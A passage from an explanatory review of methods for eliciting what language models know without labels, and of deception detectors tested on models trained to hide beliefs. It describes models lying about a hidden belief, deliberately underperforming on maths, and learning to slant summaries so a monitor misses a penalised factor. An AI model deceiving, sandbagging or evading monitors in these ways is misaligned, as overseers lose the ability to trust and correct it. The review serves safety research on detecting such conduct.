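- Bootstrapping: let the model label some claims, use those labels as examples while it labels more, and repeat.
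- Confident bootstrapping: do the same, but keep only the predictions the model is surest of.
- Consistency: among conflicting answers to one question, mark the one the model rates highest as True and the others as False.

They measured the share of the gap between a model with no help and one with correct labels that each method closed. The ranges cover results on the different datasets.

| Method | Labels as examples in the prompt | Labels for fine-tuning |
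|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels help because the examples show the model what kind of task it has and how to answer. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a percentage point of correct examples. On maths, randomly labelled examples levelled off at about 61 per cent, while correct ones reached 68. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed part of that gap, but choosing only confident predictions added little after the first round.

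So a method that needs much less compute does nearly as well as correct labels, which leaves ICM little room to improve on it. The direct comparison with ICM is less exact, because Shrivastava and colleagues had to take its scores from the original paper. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65 per cent and drifted down to 60. Someone without correct labels could not see these peaks and so would not know when to stop the search. Shrivastava and colleagues had confirmed their settings with the original team, and other researchers reported similar trouble to them.

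ICM has sometimes worked in other experiments. One member of the original team replicated the findings on a different model with separate code. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to four open models and reached at least 81 per cent on a set of everyday moral judgements. But ICM is unstable, and it is also slow because it has to score the whole set again for every proposed label. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

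The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels. The method had to give two answers to the same question matching labels if their correct labels matched, and different labels if they didn't. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question asking for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. The rule therefore requires the method to label all four true or all four false. If the model can rule out London because it is a capital, the method can then reject Saint Petersburg without any information about that city.

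ICM's 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA is therefore not a fully label-free result, and its 28-point lead over CCS there does not come from a fair comparison. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule to compare their methods with ICM, so their own scores on this dataset may also be too high. The results on maths and Alpaca do not depend on the rule.

Even there, the close match with correct labels held only for small training sets. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about ten points. Most of the simple methods gained nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. A model can probably learn something new from a large set of correct labels, whereas its own labels can only bring out knowledge it already has. The researchers did not run ICM itself at that size.

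### The part played by consistency

The two teams explain ICM's success differently. Its inventors attributed it mostly to mutual predictability. When they removed the logical rules, the best accuracy often stayed the same, but the method became less reliable. On Alpaca, it almost always gave every claim the same label without the rules. Shrivastava and colleagues found bootstrapping and consistency most useful. On Alpaca and maths, they almost matched the performance of correct labels by making the model's own direct answers consistent and then fine-tuning it on them.

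These accounts can be reconciled. In bootstrapping, the model predicts new labels from its earlier ones, so the labels tend to be predictable from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a simple form of bootstrapping approximates a search for coherent labels. The paper defines coherence as the log-probability of the entire set of labels, which a model can calculate by predicting each label from those before it. ICM uses a close variant of this measure, in which the model predicts each label from all the others.

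The consistency rule also serves a different purpose from the consistency loss in CCS. Suppose a model gives "A is better than B" a probability of 0.8 and "B is better than A" a probability of 0.7. Judged separately, both would count as true. The rule compares the two probabilities and accepts only the first statement, which cancels the model's general bias towards "True". CCS and PCA make the same kind of comparison within each contrast pair.

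This parallels the finding that PCA on contrast pairs nearly matched CCS. In both cases, a simple method recovered most of the accuracy once the researcher had set up mutually exclusive answers for the model to compare. The more elaborate components, the CCS loss and ICM's search, were not essential on these datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a probe based on mutual predictability, which did about as well as CCS. They explained that both methods search for a boundary that leaves a wide margin between two groups of activations.

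### Coherent labels and true ones

ICM and its simpler relatives show that a model can reach high accuracy on tasks that people can check without being given correct labels. That is an advance on CCS, even without the TruthfulQA result. Whether it revives the original idea depends on why coherent labels tend to be correct.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the missing supervision comes from the model's training text. On their account, a set of labels is coherent if it has a short description given everything the model has learned. Such labels will be accurate if what the model learned resembles the process that produces the right answers. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy for a method that also has some correct labels. They conjecture that coherence alone can achieve the same result, and support this with an informal argument.

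Their experiments also show the risk of pursuing coherence too far. A one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 25 to 36 per cent over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46 per cent, but identifying that round required the correct answers. In preliminary runs, the method sometimes settled on a narrow set of answers, which the researchers suspected were coherent but wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a similar limit for reinforcement learning that rewards a model for signs of its own confidence. Such training amplifies a model's existing preferences, which helps as long as the answers it is confident in tend to be correct, but every such method the researchers tested eventually collapsed.

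Training text also contains people's opinions, and coherence can recover those just as well. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to tasks including opinion surveys, where the aim is to predict what people think. ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent labels on all four datasets, by about eight points on the two surveys. This is good evidence that coherence makes labels useful, but it is also a reason not to treat coherence as a sign of truth, since the coherent labels here described opinions. The moral judgements that Alizadeh and colleagues recovered were human opinions too.

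Like the tests with role-playing characters, most of these benchmarks cannot distinguish the model's own belief from informed human opinion. The blog posts are the best exception, but Shrivastava and colleagues found that Llama already got about 75 per cent of them right without examples, and that correct labels raised this only to about 78 per cent. The model beat the annotators even without ICM. Because the annotators guessed poorly, this test is also easier than one where people share an error that the model could have learned to repeat.

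One small experiment by Qiu and colleagues comes closer to the case where nobody can check the answers. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard maths problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing. A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher when the judge measured how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. Coherence therefore carried some information that the judge could not get from single answers. A model whose false answers were consistent with one another might still pass this test.

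ICM also lacks the main appeal of CCS because it uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. If a model had learned to give the answers people expect, those answers could be highly predictable from one another and free of contradictions, and ICM would have no basis for rejecting them.

Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their methods to draw superhuman knowledge out of very powerful models, because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. Their datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, no common feature more salient than the right answer, and an objective answer to every question. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* argues that these conditions make the methods look better than they are.

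## Do the newer methods pass tests built around the old failures?

Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledged that their good results with simple label-free methods came under "idealized conditions". In February 2026, mostly the same team published *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which removes these conditions one at a time, using datasets with salient distractors, unbalanced training data or questions that have no definite answer. Performance usually fell, though not always where the theory predicted it would.

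### The models and methods

The team simulated the situation of someone who has a base model, hard questions without answers, and much easier questions with answers. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and, for some tests, the 70-billion-parameter version. The models had to judge each claim without first writing out any reasoning.

| Method | How it judges a claim | Correct labels used in training |
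|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" | None |
| Random examples | Does the same after a few examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapping | Does the same after examples that the model labelled itself | None |
| CCS, PCA and random probes | Compares the two texts of a contrast pair along one direction | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Does the same, along a direction learned from statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy questions only |
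| Ceilings | Use correct labels as examples in the prompt or to train a probe | Hard questions |

Bootstrapping stood in for the much slower ICM, which did not take these tests itself.

The label-free probes' scores are, if anything, too high, because the probes had help that a real user could not give them. The researchers used correct answers to decide which side of each probe meant "true", and they read the activations at the layer where CCS had worked best on ordinary maths problems.

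### Distractors that occur in real data

One set of tests used GSM8K, the school maths problems. Each prompt contained a problem, one right solution and one wrong one, and a claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, a feature unrelated to its correctness:

- In the sycophancy version, the person asking is unsure but mentions that a professor got a particular answer, which matches one of the solutions.
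- In the punctuation version, one solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- In the tense version, one solution is in the past or future tense.

The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the odd punctuation, and within 2 points with the change of tense. The researchers think the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three features to the model.

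This is a better test than the 2023 one with Alice's film opinions, where a probe could have succeeded by detecting that the same word appeared twice. The professor only gives a number, so the model has to find the solution that ends in that number and then relate it to the claim. Canavan and colleagues also tried Cluster-norm here, and it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA, possibly because the professor gives a different number each time, whereas Alice's opinion was always one of two words, which sorts the prompts into two obvious groups.

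The result is open to interpretation, because a professor's answer is normally good evidence. If a model becomes more confident in that answer, its belief may have changed, and a probe that follows the professor would then be reporting that belief correctly. In that case the test would not prove that the methods missed what the model believed, though this makes no difference to a user who wants right answers.

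The other distractors were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and in the version used here a statement's accuracy has no correlation with its political leaning. The researchers used one prompt to ask whether a statement was left-wing and another to ask whether it was factually correct. All the methods worked as intended on the first task. On the second, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes (described below) still gave answers that matched political leaning better than the facts. The easy-to-hard probe also failed, although it had learned from correct labels on a subject with no political content.

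The results were similar on comments from news sites. When the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers matched its toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping was the exception this time, and the PCA ensembles failed. Because a different method avoided tracking the distractor on each dataset, someone without labels would not have known which one to trust.

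Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods label mainly by salience. That is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately. They inferred that political leaning was more salient than accuracy from the fact that the methods followed it. Accuracy may also be a weak feature because a model with 8 billion parameters does not encode whether many of these statements are true, in which case no method could do much about it.

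### What happens when most answers are the same

Tom Angsten and Ami Hays noticed in 2023, while trying to replicate the original CCS study, that its experiments all used balanced data. They traced the method's dependence on balance to its normalisation step in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*. Every contrast pair contains one true and one false text, but how often the right answer is "Yes" can vary across a dataset.

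Suppose a model places every true text at +1 along some direction and every false text at −1. If "Yes" is right for 90 per cent of the questions, the "Yes" texts average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the "No" texts average −0.8. Normalisation subtracts these averages, which removes most of the information about truth. The last column below gives the variance of the differences within pairs, which PCA maximises.

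| "Yes" is right for | Pair where "Yes" is right | Pair where "No" is right | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 4 |
| 90% | +0.2, −0.2 | −1.8, +1.8 | 1.44 |
| 99% | +0.02, −0.02 | −1.98, +1.98 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0, 0 | – | 0 |

As the imbalance grows, the truth direction accounts for less of the variation, so a label-free method is more likely to pick something else. The common kind of pair also ends up so close to zero that small irregularities reverse it. For example, at 90 per cent, the model might place one pair at +0.7 and −0.7, a little less decisively than the rest. Subtracting the averages moves this pair to −0.1 and +0.1, which makes the false text look truer than the true one. A probe would then get the question wrong even if it had found the right direction.

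At 100 per cent, subtracting the averages removes the whole difference between the centres of the true and false texts. The same operation reduced CCS and labelled probes to guessing in Roger's experiments. The theorem about erasing concepts also applies here, so a linear probe trained on such data with correct labels could not beat a constant guess either.

In practice the decline was slower than this suggests. On film reviews, CCS became considerably worse once the split reached 20 to 80. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, this happened at about 10 to 90. Angsten and Hays were surprised by how well CCS held up on some datasets. But the uses that motivated the method can involve far more lopsided splits. Their example is asking whether each of an AI's proposed plans would be catastrophic for humanity, where one hopes the answer is almost always "No".

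In the 2026 tests, the team went further, varying the proportion of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0 to 100 per cent and measuring how well each method ranked right solutions above wrong ones. As the argument predicts, CCS and PCA probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse than probes trained on balanced data. But probes trained only on wrong solutions did at least as well as the balanced ones, which the argument does not predict.

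One guess is that normalisation removes only what the wrong solutions have in common. Some are absurd and others contain one small slip, so they may still vary a good deal along the truth direction, whereas correct solutions may all look about equally correct. Even if this guess is right, the favourable result has limited practical value, because people who monitor a system for rare failures have data in which nearly everything is fine, and the probes did badly on such data.

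The team tested this kind of monitoring directly on sequences of ten computer commands, some safe and some malicious. Label-free methods did poorly even with balanced training data, partly because features such as length were salient. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, every method but one had an AUROC of at most 0.75. With an AUROC of 0.75 and one malicious sequence among 99 safe ones, about 25 of the safe sequences would on average look more suspicious than the malicious one.

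The exception was the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It never sees the command data during training, so imbalance in that data can't affect it. The probe learned its direction from statements about which number is larger, yet that direction also worked for detecting malware. On the 8-billion-parameter model the same method reached 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS had reached with balanced data. Two models are not enough to tell whether this kind of transfer improves steadily with size.

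Canavan and colleagues mention one remedy they did not try. A user could get rough labels by asking the model directly and use them to select a more balanced training set. But if the rough labels follow a distractor, the new set will be balanced with respect to the distractor instead.

### Questions without an answer

A good method should also reveal when the model doesn't know. To test this on the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be the case, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted very high scores for right solutions, very low scores for wrong ones, and scores in between for the political claims.

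They measured success in two ways. One was AUROC on the maths. The other, relative confidence, is the share of the overall variation in scores that comes from variation among the maths solutions. Let G be the maths scores and P the political scores, with averages μ(G) and μ(P). Then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ(G) − μ(P))²]

Say that right solutions score +2 and wrong ones −2, in equal numbers, so that Var(G) is 4.

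| Political scores | Relative confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 2/2 = 100% | Undecided about politics, as intended |
| Half +1, half −1 | 2/2.5 = 80% | Less confident about politics than maths |
| Half +2, half −2 | 2/4 = 50% | Equally confident about both |
| All +10 | 2/27 = 7% | Scores mostly separate politics from maths |

Several methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths questions, but none of the methods that used no labels for the hard questions reached a relative confidence of 60 per cent. If the maths and political questions had the same average score, a relative confidence below 60 per cent would mean that the political scores were at least four-fifths as spread out as the maths scores.

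The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapping ranked the maths solutions well but treated the political claims like ordinary facts and marked all the liberal answers as correct. A probe trained with labels did much better when the researchers gave it a target of 0.5 for every political claim, so the activations contained a suitable direction. But setting those targets required knowing which questions had no answer.

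CCS's failure on a dataset that is half arithmetic and half politics is weaker evidence than it seems, because that mixture has an unusually obvious dividing line. The researchers call the mixture unrealistic. The bootstrapping result is more worrying because it doesn't depend on such a line. A mild leaning in the model's early answers can grow into a firm rule as those answers become examples for later ones, and ICM would probably score the resulting labels highly.

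Training a model to report its own uncertainty may not solve this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. A model that reliably gives the liberal answer would therefore tend to be confident in it, even if the question has no right answer.

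### Combining predictors and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tested two ideas for making the methods more robust. The first was ensembling. The most salient feature may be the wrong one, so they combined many predictors, hoping that some would track the truth. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the directions that PCA ranks highest.

The simplest way to combine the probes is by consensus. Each probe in turn labels the training data. If it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, the ensemble adds its scores unchanged. Otherwise, the ensemble reverses them first. This stops the probes from cancelling one another out. But it gives no extra weight to a minority of probes that track the truth, so if most of the probes partly detect the professor's opinion, the ensemble probably will too.

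The other way uses the easy questions. Each probe's weight depends on its AUROC on the labelled number comparisons, according to

weight ∝ e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

A probe that scores 0.9 on the easy questions gets a weight of e⁴, about 20 times the weight of e¹ given to a probe that scores 0.6. This weighting is similar to Burns's 2022 plan for choosing among candidate features.

The second idea is to train a single probe on both kinds of data. Its loss is a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. The hard questions show which features are salient in the data of interest, and the easy labels should rule out features unrelated to truth.

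Both ideas helped in some tests. The PCA ensembles were the only methods that avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR, but they still tracked toxicity in the news comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, the PCA ensemble weighted by easy questions did poorly on the maths. Rescaling the probes so that each contributed equally to the ensemble lowered accuracy in the test with the professor. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* concludes that the combinations improve robustness to some distractors without solving the problem.

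Better weighting would not help against a feature such as "what an informed person would say", because that feature also gets number comparisons right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. When training depends only on a model's behaviour, even perfect feedback on the questions people can check does not guarantee honest answers to the rest.

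### Failures that nobody would notice

The researchers found all of these failures because they had the right answers. Label-free methods are most useful where there are none, for example when searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail silently there. It would still return confident labels, and its good record on GSM8K would give people reason to trust them until the errors had serious consequences.

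Research on reinforcement learning without labels has already produced failures of this kind. In a common version, the model answers each problem several times, the most frequent answer counts as correct, and training rewards the model for giving it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, describes a run in which reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps while the reward itself kept rising. In another run, the model's accuracy fell from 44 to 2.4 per cent as the reward rose.

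Some of these collapses produce signs a person can spot without labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that rewarding a model for the probability of its whole answer led to very short answers, since each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty about each next word led to repetition. Majority voting degraded more slowly and showed neither symptom, so its decline would be harder to see.

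A small trial run may not reveal the problem either. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, notes that collapse under majority voting appears only when training uses many problems. Ding attributes this to the problems sharing the model's parameters, which means that reinforcing an answer to one problem also shifts the answers to others. In a small network, removing the direction the problems shared prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

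According to *Checking the Checkers*, correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse in one study when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Techniques that only stabilise training can delay a collapse, but they cannot correct a majority answer that is consistently wrong.

### What the tests left out

Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes, so their results don't directly cover methods that fine-tune the model. This gap is significant because ICM and its simpler alternatives got some of their best scores with fine-tuning. The study also left out weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Those methods may improve quickly, since Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that autonomous AI agents now outperform human researchers at improving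 them.

Weak-to-strong training may have trouble with misleading features too, as *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) suggests. The paper studied data in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer, except in a minority of examples. With enough data, the strong student model always improved on its weak teacher if that minority made up the same share of both models' training data. When the shares differed, the benefit shrank with the square of the difference, so a gap of 30 percentage points would reduce it nine times as much as a gap of 10. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about recovered some of the loss, but that might backfire in a case like the political claims, where the model was confident without good reason.

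The 2026 tests also left out consistency rules richer than those in CCS and bootstrapping, as well as models that deliberately resist elicitation. A stricter set of rules might exclude a distractor such as political leaning, so defenders can still argue that the approach could work. The absence of resistant models favours the critics, because the tests used only base models, which are not trained to hide anything.

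The researchers still asked for better label-free methods, and for developers to evaluate them on data with the difficulties that real uses would bring. In a comment on the earlier post by Shrivastava and colleagues, a member of the team wrote that it would be exciting to see a technique solve 90 per cent of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting the differences between a benchmark and reality. The team member was sceptical of simply training on easy questions, which in the team's experience doesn't work very well when the hard questions are different enough.

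## What do critics and defenders recommend, and do methods with labels avoid the problem?

In late 2023, five of the six DeepMind researchers who wrote the fullest critique of CCS polled themselves on its prospects. They estimated a more than 95 per cent chance that CCS would not directly help alignment, and a 70 per cent chance that the wider family of consistency methods would not.

The DeepMind team had planned to use CCS in a deception detector that would compare a model's latent knowledge with its output, but they ran into trouble with CCS before they could build it. They then returned to roughly the view they had held before CCS appeared, that a full solution to the problem of latent knowledge is somewhere between very difficult and nearly impossible, and that partial solutions are hard but possible. The Alignment Research Center had already warned that a dishonest reporter could learn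 to look consistent. The DeepMind team thought that CCS did nothing to address this warning, and that its results on ordinary cases gave no reason for optimism about its successors.

They also listed what would change their minds about the wider family:

1. A demonstration, from the network's mechanisms, that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates.
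2. A label-free loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge.
3. An objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that a search has found.

Later work has made some progress on separating a model's own knowledge from simulated knowledge. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe that could still read a model's usual view while the model played a character who disagreed. But the probe needed labels, and the experiment didn't show how the network stores or uses the feature it found. ICM's mutual predictability objective improves on the CCS loss but can still score a truth-like feature above the truth.

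The DeepMind team thought the need for an objective test came closest to their real disagreement with Burns. In their view, he and his co-authors had given no evidence that the features CCS found included the model's own knowledge, since CCS could have reached the same accuracy by finding a simulated expert's knowledge.

### Milder verdicts

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, reviewed the 2022 paper more favorably about a year after it came out. Chan agreed that plain CCS was not a promising way to get knowledge out of language models, and that the contrast pairs explained most of its success, but still encouraged work in the area. Chan had expected such a simple method to fail and was surprised by how well it did. Chan concluded that someone should try the obvious approach even when it seems bound to fail, because how it fails can be informative.

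Chan doubted that a linear probe could handle the worst case, in which a model's answers are as misleading as possible, since models probably have no single direction for truth. How closely some direction tracks truth in ordinary cases seemed to Chan a matter of degree that only experiments could settle. (Chan had done little probing work and spent about eight hours on the review.)

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the Alignment Research Center's report, questioned whether doing without labels was the right goal. In an exchange with Burns, he argued that adding any available labels can only make a method more likely to work. He therefore saw label-free training as useful mainly for validation. If a probe becomes accurate only with the labels, researchers should suspect that it has overfitted to the labelled questions. He was unsure whether to train on consistency and check against labels,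 or the reverse.

Burns largely agreed about validation, but did not see what a consistency check would add to a probe trained with labels. He thought researchers would learn little if the probe passed. The negation detectors in LLaMA 30B are evidence for his view, since they were almost perfectly consistent but useless for finding truth. But a failed check can be informative. Levinstein and Herrmann's labelled probes probably did not respond to the word "doesn't". If so, they would have given a sentence and its negation nearly the same output, and a consistency check could have exposed the fault without labels for the negated sentences.

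Burns still hoped to identify the truth by combining enough label-free properties, including his tests for choosing among the last few candidates. He did not expect human oversight to help much with that.

A reader of his proposal pointed out a risk for any method that depends on how networks happen to represent things. If developers train a model against a probe's outputs, the model may learn to pass the probe without becoming honest. The reader thought such a probe could still be useful for testing other techniques, as long as nobody optimised against it too hard. The same risk applies to probes trained with labels.

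### Whose knowledge do the labels record?

The DeepMind team originally liked CCS because supervision makes it easy to confuse what researchers know, what they think the model knows and what the model actually knows. They later added that avoiding labels matters most in the worst case, and that supervised probes are probably feasible in many ordinary cases and a good place to start.

The confusion does harm when the experts' labels contain mistakes. Suppose experts label 1,000 statements, and the model agrees with them on 970 and is right about the other 30. A probe that reports the model's belief matches 97 per cent of the labels, while a probe that reports expert opinion matches all of them. If the model represents expert opinion at all, training on these labels will favour it. The experts could try leaving out every statement they are unsure of. If that removed all 30 mistakes, both probes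 would match every remaining label, and training would not favour either.

Weak-to-strong training has the same problem, because the weaker model that supplies the labels can mislabel questions that the stronger model could answer correctly. Training on easy questions avoids wrong labels but works only if the training carries over to hard ones, which it did only sometimes in the 2026 tests.

Researchers can also label a model's answers as honest or dishonest, rather than labeling statements as true or false, and train a detector on the labeled answers. This requires examples in which they can be confident that the model believes the opposite of what it wrote.

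### Why examples of deception are hard to label

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, another Google DeepMind paper, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some result.

Much apparent deception may be closer to an opossum's reflex of playing dead when it feels threatened than to a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the opponent will conclude. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might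 have picked up a habit of harsher wording. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the monitor would conclude.

Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may not have been lying, just as a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar is not lying to the reader.

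Prompts may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning, whereas it almost always dropped the MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. The researchers suspect that the Qwen prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, anyone who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would have labelled sincere answers as lies.

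The obvious remedies help only in part. Many models write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer, and an explicit plan to deceive there is good evidence of deception. But if the labels come only from written reasoning, any deception the model does not write down will count as honesty. Training a model to lie may teach it to lie by reflex. Studying agents lets researchers compare a model's actions with its words, but it also adds possible explanations for each action. Smith and colleagues do not rule out that a detector developed on simple lies could work on strategic ones, but they object that nobody can currently test this.

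Their account of belief makes the DeepMind team's demand for an objective test look even harder to meet. On this account, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain. Several descriptions of its beliefs may predict its behaviour equally well, and there may then be no further fact about which one is right.

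### Detectors tested on models trained to lie

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute set out to build better examples. They first examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. In most families, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

They then trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some have a hidden belief about the user's gender. When one of these models is asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings and writes in its reasoning that the user is female, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Other models invent academic citations, or deliberately do badly at maths when the question is in English.

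To check that the beliefs were real, the researchers kept only answers whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, and they also tried tasks unlike those used in training. Among the gender models, the older Qwen acted on its belief in 60 per cent of cases and the newer one in 78 per cent. On new maths questions, the other models reasoned about underperforming 94 per cent of the time.

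The researchers tested three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning:

- The Apollo probe, which other researchers introduced in 2025, learns from activations on true and false statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses no activations. It asks 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

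Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives medians for lies the models told because of a prompt and for lies that came from training.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
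| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With an AUROC of 0.75, the Apollo probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer about three-quarters of the time, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance, probably because its threshold was badly placed. The researchers had set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of a standard set of chat responses, and it no longer separated lies from honest answers. Correcting it would require known lies from the model under suspicion.

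The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did little better than chance when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to hide its belief about gender. Those two detectors evidently struggle with this kind of lie whether it comes from training or from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training seems to have caused its decline.

A fourth detector, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better on the trained models. It read their written reasoning along with their answers and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score is inflated because the researchers had kept only lies where the model's belief was clear from its reasoning. They point out that some circularity is unavoidable, since proving that a model is lying requires establishing what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Such a test can therefore include only lies that some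 method can already detect.

The results for prompted lies were more encouraging. Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. But the best single-layer detector for GLM 5.1, one of the stronger models, reached only 0.91. If 1,000 answers included ten lies, a detector that caught 91 per cent of lies and cleared 91 per cent of honest answers would flag about nine of the lies and 89 honest answers.

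Small errors in method can also inflate results in this field. According to the original report, the Apollo probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the published code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73 per cent.

They think it is plausible that a lie detector will be one useful tool among many, even if it partly responds to misbehaviour in general. But they think detectors are far from being able to support claims such as a 95 per cent probability that a model does not believe it has some harmful goal.

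The results show that labels are not enough to make a reliable lie detector. But none of the detectors tested was a label-free consistency method, so the results leave open how CCS would have done on the same models.

### Deception without a false statement

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. In an American perjury case, an examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had an account in Zurich. That was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

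Smith and colleagues suggested that a detector of knowing falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, disputes this with experiments on three small models. Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and one that was misleading but not false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When instructed to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 67 times. Mistral chose it 22 times, fewer than expected from guessing.

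Berger then trained truth probes with labels, either on bare statements or on statements that followed a question in a short dialogue. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer that the probes flagged.

| Model | Training | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Bare statements | 84 | 54 | 23 |
| Llama | Dialogue | 84 | 74 | 7 |
| Mistral | Bare statements | 79 | 57 | 28 |
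| Mistral | Dialogue | 65 | 82 | 19 |
| Gemma | Bare statements | 84 | 47 | 18 |
| Gemma | Dialogue | 80 | 64 | 5 |

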